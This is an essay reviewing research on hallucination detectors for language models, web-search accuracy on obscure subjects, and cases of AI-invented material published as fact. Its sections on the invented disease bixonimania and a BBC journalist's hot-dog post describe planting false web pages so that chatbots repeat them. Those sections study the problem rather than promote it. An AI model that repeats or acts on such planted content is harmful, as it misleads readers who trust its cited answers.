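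Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sort a model's answers into groups with the same meaning before measuring how much they disagree. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simplest version,

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a model is asked five times who wrote *The Lamps of Kerrow*. Three replies name Agnes Tull, the right author, in different words. One names Edith Marsh and one names John Carrow. The groups contain 3, 1 and 1 answers, so the semantic entropy is

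−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95

If all five replies named different people, the entropy would be ln 5, or 1.61. A method that compared exact wording would also give 1.61 here, because no two replies use the same words.

If all five replies wrongly name Edith Marsh, there is one group, *p* is 1, and the entropy is zero, the same as for five correct answers. The method would therefore cast more doubt on the first set of replies, where the most common answer is right, than on these five wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and claim only to detect errors that vary at random.

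Across five sets of questions and six models, with ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. Some of its mistakes came from how it grouped answers by meaning. For example, it wrongly flagged answers about the launch of BSkyB's digital service because some gave the full date and others only the year.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. They split the biographies into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the answers across each claim's questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were likely to be true. The result is encouraging for obscure subjects, although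 the sample is small and many such subjects have no Wikipedia page.

It is unclear which way of comparing answers works best. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested several detectors on two small models. For one model, counting shared words worked best (AUROC 0.84, against 0.69 for semantic entropy). For the other, semantic entropy worked best (0.89). But the models answered only 12 and 5 of the 200 questions correctly, too few to establish a ranking.

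### Asking who wrote an invented book

Repeatedly asking a model whether a book exists may reveal little, because the model can easily answer yes every time. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) instead asked models to name a work's authors. They had six models each list 1,000 titles of computer science books and articles, and counted a title as invented if a web search for it found nothing. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles and ChatGPT 60%.

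The researchers then asked the same model for each title's authors in three separate conversations, and had it estimate how much the three lists overlapped. They compared this with asking ten times whether the title existed. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, comparing author lists worked better. For GPT-4 the two methods were about equally good, with AUROCs of 0.88 for author lists and 0.89 for the best of three wordings of the direct question. Combining both methods gave the best results for every model.

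The check can miss an invented book when the model names the same authors each time. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also wrongly treat a real book as invented when the model can produce the title but has not learned who wrote it, because its guesses then disagree. This second error is likely to be common for little-known novels.

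In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) found that correct answers to a question resemble each other more closely than wrong ones. Given 30 to 50 labelled answers, their program sorted the rest into correct and wrong with an F1 score above 90%. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged.) But they included only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly. If a model has learned nothing about a novel, there may be no group of correct answers to find.

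### Token probabilities and stated certainty

A low probability for a word is a warning sign that the model may have invented a detail. Checking this takes little extra computation, because the model already calculates the probability of each word it generates. Manakul and colleagues give the example of "Lionel Messi is a", after which "footballer" is very likely. After "John Smith is a", many professions are plausible, so whichever one the model generates will have a low probability.

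Averaging over a sentence can hide a single invented name. Suppose a model gives nine words of a sentence a probability of 90% each and an invented surname 5%. The average of −ln *p* is 0.39, almost the same as for a sentence in which every word has a probability of 67%. The highest value, which belongs to the least likely word, does distinguish the two sentences, since it is 3.0 in the first and 0.4 in the second. On GPT-3's passages, the highest value was better than the average at finding sentences with errors, though both were worse than SelfCheckGPT. A word in a true statement may also have a low probability only because the model could have phrased the statement in several ways.

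Post-training can weaken the link between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities were well calibrated after the first stage of training, but much less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

Post-training also affects how certain an answer sounds. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models called Bielik to identify 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 with invented names. In 2,520 answers, the models declined twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged the models from expressing doubt. But with the same prompt, Gemma 4 12B declined all five times it was asked about 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the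 famous ones. A confident answer from Gemma is therefore at least some evidence that the athlete exists, but a confident answer from Bielik is almost none.

Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "True" as a confidence score. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, this method had an average AUROC of 0.70. It seemed to improve with model size, so it may work better on current models.

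### Judging real conversations

Models can also judge text without comparing samples or measuring probabilities. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, tested this on AuthenHallu, a set of 800 exchanges from real user conversations with 25 chatbots in 2023. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of them (31.4%). The definition was broad, since only 157 of these replies contradicted facts about the world and most of the others did not fit the user's request. Replies about mathematics and dates had the highest rates, so the overall rate is a poor guide to hallucination about obscure entities.

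Ren and colleagues then gave the exchanges to six open models and asked whether each reply contained a hallucination:

| | Flagged replies that were hallucinations | Hallucinations flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 63% | 65% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 72% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 50% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 49% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 46% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 28% | 38% |

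Flagging every reply would give an F1 of 48%. Three of the models scored only slightly higher, and Mistral scored lower. Having the models vote did not beat the best single model, probably because they made many of the same mistakes. Part of the difficulty is the task itself, since when three people independently labelled the same 200 conversations, the average F1 between pairs was 74%. Ren and colleagues did not test SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy or probes on these conversations.

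### Probes that read a model's activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers with which a model represents each word internally, called activations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. For each piece of a word, the probe calculates

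warning score = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

*h* is the list of activations from a layer near the end of the model, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant *b*. The function *σ* turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest score among its pieces.

To train the weights, Obeso and colleagues asked five open models for long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, publications and court cases, and added some trivia questions. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and citation in the long answers and labelled it as supported or not. In total there were about 25,000 labelled answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs were:

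| | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe plus changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes transferred well to new subjects. Obeso and colleagues had not used the sets of medical and mathematical questions in training. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did. The better version in the last column adds small trainable parts to the model. These can change what the model writes, although an extra penalty during training kept the changes very small.

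The best probe on long answers caught only 72% of invented entities when the researchers set it to flag 10% of the real ones. Suppose a description of an obscure novel contains 20 names and dates, 8 of them invented. The probe would flag about 6 of the invented ones and 1 of the real ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. When they made Llama stop and abstain as soon as a probe score was too high, its remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of its correct answers.

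Probing the model that writes a text requires access to that model's activations, which outside users of Claude, GPT or Gemini do not have. They could instead run the finished text through an open model that has its own probe. Obeso and colleagues found that this typically lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04 among their five models. However, every probe did worse on text by larger models than by smaller ones, possibly because the larger models stated facts that the checking model did not know. Text from a leading model of late 2026 could be even harder for an open model to check.

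These probes also focus on invented entities and can miss false statements about real ones. In ChatGPT's account of *The Magpie*, a probe might flag the invented Miss Frawley but miss the invented question from Jeannette Bawden, who is a real character. Obeso and colleagues note that their probes sometimes flag false phrases as well as names, though they did not train the probes specifically to do so.

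### How much the test scores mean

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that many published scores come from flaws in the test sets. They ran 22 detectors on six test sets. Four of the sets put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt, so a detector can learn differences in wording. On one of those four, a program that only compared the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98.

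The other two sets used answers that models had written freely. On one, which covers questions from several fields, two supervised probes reached 0.91, while methods that need no labelled examples stayed near chance. No method exceeded 0.57 on the other, which tests whether a model accurately reports documents it has been given, a different task from recalling facts about an obscure novel. The results support Obeso and colleagues' finding that probes can work, but high scores on the four flawed sets are poor evidence for any detector.

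A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when invented details are rare. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the first piece of each invented passage. Its AUROC was 0.90, but its average precision was only 36%, compared with 2.4% for random flagging. The detector was useful, but most of its alarms could still be false.

Some internal measures respond to the style of a text as well as its accuracy. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that one such measure detected incoherent text almost perfectly. On false statements about history, the highest AUROC of any measure was 0.75, for the most severe errors. Since invented plots are usually coherent, a measure that mainly detects incoherence would miss most of them.

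### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder it is to catch errors that a model repeats. They asked four models trivia and science questions and collected 15 further samples for each wrong answer. If all of them gave the same wrong answer, the error counted as repeated. The AUROCs covered these ranges:

| | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
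|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails largely because Tan and colleagues chose errors that the model repeats, and identical answers have an entropy of zero. The drop in probe performance is more informative because this choice of errors doesn't guarantee it. Repeated errors are hard to distinguish from correct answers even using the model's internal states.

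Repeated errors stayed about as common or rose slightly from small to large models, while varying errors fell sharply. If this continues in newer models, comparing answers will catch a smaller share of their mistakes. Common misconceptions cause some repeated errors. On a test of such misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, against 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. For obscure books, confusion with a famous book of the same title is probably a more important cause. A model that attributes Stuart Woods's *Choke* to Chuck Palahniuk may well do so every time.

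A second model helps detect invented details because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer. A second model may help less with namesakes, because most mentions of *Choke* in both models' training text probably refer to the better-known one.

Changing the question can also expose an error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur however it is worded. It calls the recurring errors "confabulation", a word Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that vary. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested questions that require choosing between two scientists. In 61% of its errors, one Claude configuration correctly answered separate questions about the facts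 that should have decided the choice. Asking about the facts separately can reveal a contradiction, but only if the model has learned them.

In long descriptions, later inventions may be harder to catch than earlier ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims by four small Qwen 3 models. Entropy was 28 to 34% lower when a claim directly followed another unsupported claim than when it was the first in a run. Once a model has invented a sister for the heroine, for example, it may give consistent answers about what the sister does next.

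### Falsehood or unfamiliarity

A detector can get a good score by recognizing obscure subjects, without distinguishing true from false statements about them. Suppose a test has 100 questions about famous novels, of which a model gets 10 wrong, and 100 about obscure novels, of which it gets 70 wrong. A detector gives every answer about an obscure novel a high score and every other answer a low one. If ties count as half, its AUROC is

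0.875 × 0.75 + ½ × (0.875 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.75) = 0.81

because 70 of the 80 wrong answers concern obscure novels, but only 30 of the 120 right ones do. That is higher than semantic entropy's average in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, yet among answers about obscure novels the detector does no better than chance.

Brzezinka's experiment separates these two abilities better than most. Besides athletes, it includes 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names each of writers, musicians and cities. Before a model starts its answer, the detector measures how concentrated its internal activity is. One version squares each activation, divides it by the total of all the squares to get a share *p*, and adds up the squares of the shares. If 100 units are equally active, the sum is 0.01, and if one unit accounts for all the activity, it is 1. Activity tended to be more concentrated for familiar names,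 in line with the known-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found. For athletes, the better of this measure and a similar one gave these AUROCs across the four Bielik models:

| What the detector had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Famous from invented athletes | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Famous from obscure but real athletes | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Obscure but real from invented athletes | 0.70 to 0.82 |
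| Wrong from right answers about famous athletes | 0.68 to 0.78 |

The last row leaves out comparisons with fewer than eight athletes on either side. The detector identified famous people almost perfectly but was poor at distinguishing obscure people from invented ones. The scores in the last row are weaker than they look, because Brzezinka chose each model's best layer afterwards, which can produce a score of about 0.7 even with random labels. Results were similar for famous and invented writers. This detector could be used to flag people a model has not learned about, but not to detect when the model is about to invent a detail about someone it has learned about, such as a title the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

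A trained probe did better on one of these comparisons, separating wrong from right answers about famous athletes with an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model. But the model was wrong about only nine athletes in that comparison, and probes did much worse in several other comparisons, so the result is weak evidence that the probe detected falsehood.

Semantic entropy was worse at recognizing invented athletes, scoring 0.71 to 0.83. Brzezinka concludes that it is better at detecting wrong answers, where it scored 0.78 to 0.87. But the scores for detecting wrong answers cover all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, about whom any specific answer is wrong. Semantic entropy may therefore have scored well partly by recognizing unfamiliar names. The scores for internal activity in the last row of the table cover only famous athletes, so they are not directly comparable.

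The same question arises for the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained. They labelled a name or date as hallucinated when Claude could not find enough information about it. A real minor character whom no website mentions would get that label, so the probe may partly learn to flag poorly documented details. The test answers were labelled the same way, so a high test score would not rule this out. The labelling system also made ordinary mistakes. When the researchers inserted errors into Wikipedia passages, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

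A more direct test would use only obscure novels and score the detector separately on each description, so that telling obscure books from famous ones would not improve its results. Farquhar and colleagues' biographies come closest, because all 21 people were little documented, but 150 claims are too few to show how well the method works within one biography. Until someone runs a larger test, the best-supported use of these detectors is to decide when a model should search for documents or abstain, as Brzezinka proposes. A high warning score is a good reason to look for a source, but it is not good evidence that a little-known book does not exist.

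## Whether web search makes answers about obscure entities reliable

With web search switched on, an assistant such as ChatGPT decides whether to search, writes a query, reads some of the results and writes an answer, usually with links. It can then name the author of a forgotten novel without having learned the name beforehand, but it may fail to find a page that names the author, mistake a page about a different novel for the right one, or report the name incorrectly.

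### Accuracy with and without search

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, a paper since updated with tests from August 2026, put the same 783 questions to four models with and without search. The questions concern facts from before May 2024, which the models could have learned in training. Each model decided for itself whether to search, up to twice per question. A second set of 288 questions covers facts that changed after training, such as who now runs a company. For these, Kale compared the models' built-in search with a separate program that searched Google for them:

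| | Older facts, no search | Older facts, with search | Recent changes, built-in search | Recent changes, Google program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

Search removed between half and two thirds of the failures on older facts. On recent changes, the built-in search did much worse than the Google program, so the right pages were usually available. Kale attributes most of these failures to badly worded queries and poor choices of source, and few to misreading.

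Search also made the models overconfident, so their stated confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct answer. When the first search failed, searching again seldom helped. On older facts, GPT-5-mini was right 86% of the time when it searched once and 65% when it searched twice, though it probably searched twice mostly on harder questions.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, show a similar gain. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that the startup Oumi tested them on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 alone gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google objects that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for.

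Neither test focuses on obscure subjects. Search should help with those when a good page exists, as retrieval did for GPT-3 on unpopular subjects. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), search raised three small models' scores by an average of 25 percentage points on looking up entries in a shipping code that few people know by heart but anyone can find online.

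Even with retrieval, rare subjects remain harder than popular ones. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that uses Wikipedia and Wikidata to answer questions about things shown in pictures. It answered correctly on 74% of questions about subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month, and on 41% for subjects with fewer than 100. The researchers also sorted 1,200 failures by hand. In 26% the subject was missing from the collection, in 12% the search missed a page that was there, and in 8% the model had the right page and still answered wrongly. They attribute the difference between popular and rare subjects to gaps in the collection, because a rival system showed nearly the same difference. But rare things are also harder for both systems to recognize in a picture, which could also explain that result.

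### Names that several entities share

Some questions about obscure entities have more than one right answer because different things share a name. Stuart Woods and Chuck Palahniuk each wrote a novel called *Choke*, but a test that accepts only "Stuart Woods" as the author marks "Chuck Palahniuk" as an error. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *LongTailQA*, found such shared names in 8 to 30% of the long-tail questions in PopQA and two similar test sets, WITQA and EntityQA. *A²Search* (2025) checked the answers of five search systems against the evidence they had found, and identified a valid alternative answer for 14.7% of PopQA questions.

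When Xion and colleagues reworded the questions to specify the entity, accuracy rose by up to 24.7%. Systems with retrieval gained significantly more than models without it, presumably because a clearer question also makes a better search query. The older scores on these sets therefore understate how well models can answer questions about obscure subjects. They may still be a fair estimate of accuracy when someone types only a title, since users leave names ambiguous too.

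Search programs also have trouble with rare names. Many turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, then look for passages whose lists are similar to the query's. *RPDR* (2026) reports that when a name is rare, these programs mostly match its common part, such as "John". A famous namesake makes this worse. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of Billy Preston, the name of both a musician and a basketball player. Someone who asks where Billy Preston grew up, meaning the basketball player, could get the musician's home town, with a link to a good page about the musician.

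Fetching more documents did not help in Xion and colleagues' tests, although models did very well when they were given exactly the right information. The extra documents may be about someone else with the same name, such as a different Billy Preston. Xion and colleagues conclude that systems need to filter out irrelevant documents.

More searching does not reliably help newer models either. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 22 searches per task and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 14. V4-Flash also read about two thirds more text, but its score of 53.9 was almost the same as V3.2's 54.4. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest score, 68.8.

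### Missing pages and filled gaps

A search returns results even when no page describes the subject. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) asked models to recommend "skills", packages of instructions that an AI agent can install. With search on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended 6,039 different skills, and 49% of them did not exist. The words in an invented name often appear together somewhere on the web, so a search can find the phrase even if there is no such skill. GPT-5.4-mini, also with search, invented only 6.5% of its names, so reliability depends heavily on how a model treats weak results.

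An assistant may also rely on a less credible source. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. Among the sources of known reliability that GPT-5 cited, 77% were credible for health claims and 69% for local claims, compared with 90% and 66% for Qwen Chat. The study used only 20 claims per topic, so it is weak evidence about thinly covered subjects. The percentages also exclude unrated websites, which may be the only sources on a little-known novel.

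When the pages an assistant finds do not contain the answer, it should say so. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) found that the model it tested often gave a wrong answer instead, and that this was a major source of its errors. This may explain why ChatGPT invented dialogue from *The Magpie* and gave a reference to Faded Page with it. A reader who sees such a reference cannot tell which sentences came from the page and which from the model.

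A model with web search can also deny a fact that appears in its source. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview responded that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organization's site, which lists him. This mistake is easy to spot for a celebrity, but readers would probably accept a similar reply about a minor novelist's prize as a careful answer.

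### Citations that do not support the sentence

A link can also lead to a real page that does not support the answer. Bob Marley's home opened as a museum in May 1986, but according to The Star, Google's AI Overview gave the year as 1987 and linked to three pages. One was a Facebook post with no opening date, one was a travel blog with an inexact date, and one was a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

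Oumi found that these mismatches became more common as the answers improved. The linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October 2025 and 56% in February 2026. Given the accuracy figures, this means the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Gemini 3 may have learned more in training and rely less on the pages it links to. If so, its links are least useful for obscure subjects, where its memory is also least reliable.

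Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, covering 761,495 citations, in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten models with search, then downloaded the cited pages. A grader model checked whether each page supported the sentence that cited it and whether it was a suitable kind of source (a personal blog, for example, would fail on a medical question). It classified 30.6% of the citations as misrepresenting the page and 27.1% as coming from unsuitable sources. In most of the misrepresentations, little or nothing on the page matched the sentence.

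Models that cited fewer unsuitable sources tended to misrepresent more of the pages they cited. GPT-5's rates were 8% for unsuitable sources and 42% for misrepresented pages, while a Claude Haiku model's were 30% and 12%. Seo and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the pages they could not download were often forum posts. That makes sense for the rate of unsuitable sources, but there is no obvious reason why models would misrepresent forum posts more often than other pages.

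Other estimates vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40 to 80%, depending on the system. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites an audit by Xu and colleagues in which about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. The systems, questions and standards of support all differ, so there is no single rate for search assistants. None of these tests singles out obscure subjects. HalluHard comes closest because it includes little-cited research papers. On those, about half of GPT-5.2's claims lacked support from the paper they cited, even with search.

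### An invented disease

The failures described so far can occur even when the page itself is sound. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team tested what happens when it is not by inventing bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. The team published two blog posts about the condition and posted two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

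The papers contain deliberate signs that they are fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university and its city do not exist. One title describes the study as having "a real BS design". The text states that the entire paper, including its 50 patients, is made up. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the listed funder is the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

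Chatbots reported the disease as real anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said blue light causes it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen.

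Other researchers also missed the clues, citing one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed journal and describing bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. The preprint server has since removed both papers, and the journal has retracted the article. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026.

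The published accounts do not give the share of answers that repeated the fake, so the experiment shows only that chatbots can repeat it. Jung and Gonen found that models also describe invented medical terms that nobody has planted anywhere, so a confident answer about bixonimania by itself would be weak evidence that a chatbot drew on the planted texts. Mentions of blue light are better evidence. Nothing in the name suggests it, so the chatbots that mentioned it unprompted almost certainly got it from those texts.

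Osmanovic Thunström presents this mainly as a case about training data, but the dates suggest that search was at least partly responsible. The first blog post appeared in March 2024, the first paper in late April and the second in May. A chatbot that described the disease in April had more likely found a recent page than learned about it in training, which usually ends months before a model's release. Some of those answers may have been based only on the blog posts.

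### When one page is the whole record

Bixonimania was easy to plant because nobody else had written about it. If 200 web pages discuss a famous novel, one false page is about half a per cent of the total, and a search will probably also return pages that contradict it. If a forgotten novel has only one accurate page, a false page makes up half the total, and if it has none, a search can find only the false page.

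Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, showed how little effort it takes to get a false claim into a search-based answer. He published a post on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. A day later, Google's answer also put him first and cited the championship. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain mentions that his site gets little traffic. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that the topic is easy to dominate because hardly anyone searches for it.

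Google replied that most such examples are unrealistic searches that people wouldn't make. That is a fair defence of its average accuracy, but not of its accuracy on obscure subjects such as forgotten novels, which hardly anyone searches for either.

A web page can be false without anyone intending harm, because a language model may have written it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector labelled as AI-generated about 16% of 19,154 pages cited by AI search engines. This figure does not measure how many sources are false, because such detectors make mistakes and a generated page can be accurate.

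Some evidence suggests that AI-generated pages influence answers more when other sources are scarce. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* describes a test by The Guardian in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI systems of Elon Musk's company xAI, nine times across just over a dozen questions. It cited Grokipedia on subjects such as Iran's political institutions, but not on heavily covered ones such as the attack on the US Capitol. The Guardian chose the questions, so the count doesn't show how often ChatGPT typically cites Grokipedia, but the pattern is consistent with ChatGPT using it when it finds few other sources.

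Generated pages also undermine claim-by-claim checking. In the earlier example of the imaginary *Lamps of Kerrow*, a catalogue and a review supported 5 of a description's 12 claims and contradicted 2. If a bookshop posted that description on its website, a checker that searched the web would find support for the other 5 claims, including the false ones about the nurse and the regional prize. Although the description would be no more accurate, its measured factual precision would rise from 42% to at least 83%, and to 100% if the checker went by the bookshop's page where it conflicts with the older sources.

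Other sites may copy the bookshop's page, so counting sources does not solve this problem. The journal article on bixonimania added a second source but no new evidence. A checker would have to ask how each page's author could know the fact, and count only pages that do not depend on one another. For a novel, suitable sources might be a review from the year it came out or the book itself. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that search results made models better at detecting and correcting false statements, but the benefit depended on the quality of the pages, and the strongest models gained little.

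### How much of the problem search has solved

Search has solved most of the problem for facts that a reliable page states plainly. With search, models answer about 90% of short questions correctly, far more than the same models do from memory. The remaining failures in Kale's tests came mostly from poor searching, which developers can improve. Search also gives readers a link to open.

The argument that search has only moved the problem is strongest for details that few pages contain. An assistant can now find out who wrote *The Magpie* and when it appeared, because catalogues record such things, but what the guests say at the dinner party may appear only in the book itself. *The Magpie* is in the public domain, so an assistant may be able to find the full text and answer from it. For a novel still in copyright, it may find only a catalogue entry and a publisher's blurb. It then has to abstain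 or invent the rest, and its answer will include links either way.

How often assistants invent details is still unknown, because the large tests of 2025 and 2026 use questions whose answers are on the web. The proposed test of 400 catalogue novels could measure this if researchers ran it with search on and off, and reported separate results for novels whose text can't be found through search.

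## Generated background published as fact, and how readers take it

Newspapers, a book publisher and a streaming service have presented invented details to the public as fact. In most of the known cases, someone who knew the subject well noticed the mistake, but there may be nobody who knows a forgotten novel well enough to do that.

### Invented books, quotations and staff

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which do not exist. According to the writers' association PEN America, the list credited the invented titles to real authors, such as Isabel Allende and Percival Everett, and gave each one a blurb and a reason to read it. The real books included Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*. Some of the authors objected publicly, including Min Jin Lee, who posted that she had not written *Nightshade Market* and would not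 be writing it.

King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst, had supplied the list as part of a supplement. The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia told 404 Media, the news site that broke the story, that he had made the list with AI and had not checked it. He also said he used AI "for background" on some stories and usually tried to verify the results. King Features stopped working with him. The Sun-Times removed the list from its website and promised to hold the material it buys to its own standards. Another article in the supplement quoted Catherine Furst as a food anthropologist at Cornell University, but The Guardian could not find her name in the staff directory.

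Some readers went looking for the books. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that borrowers had been asking for non-existent books since late 2022, and that the problem grew in the summer of 2025, when several people requested the same invented titles. One librarian's impression does not establish how common such requests are, but it shows that people acted on what they had read. Similarly, ChatGPT wrongly told people that Soundslice, a sheet-music service, could import guitar music typed out as text. According to the programmer Willison, Soundslice's Adrian Holovaty noticed people trying to do this and added the feature.

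Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, published on 12 May 2026, contained invented quotations. Five days after publication, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of a quotation attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 quotations that did not hold up, including one that the journalist Kara Swisher never said, which he corrected in a new edition. The book had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He says that he and his editors caught obvious inventions, such as dead links, but missed some that read well.

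Rosenbaum also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. This is plausible, but it is only his own account, and he relies on a chatbot again in the article, quoting ChatGPT on OpenAI's position on truth. The New York Times also corrected an article that month, in which a reporter had used an AI tool's summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation.

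Within two months, a website called News-USA Today quoted five supposed experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, who don't exist. In a June 2026 post that Techdirt republished, the EFF's Josh Richman describes trying to reach the site and getting no answer. The site then quoted a sixth invented person, this time as the EFF's executive director. The EFF suspects AI but has no proof that a model made up the names.

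In November 2025, Amazon's Prime Video began offering AI-generated video recaps of *Fallout*, *Bosch* and a few other shows (Alston, 2025, *Prime Video Pulls AI Show Recaps After Fans Spot Fallout Errors*). The *Fallout* recap set a flashback in "1950s America", though it takes place in 2077. The technology site Thurrott adds that the recap also got the ending of the first season wrong, stating that one character tells the heroine to die or join him. Viewers pointed out the mistakes online, and Amazon had withdrawn the recaps by 12 December. According to The Verge, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), the feature was supposed to analyse the show's plot, so it probably misread available material rather than guessing from memory.

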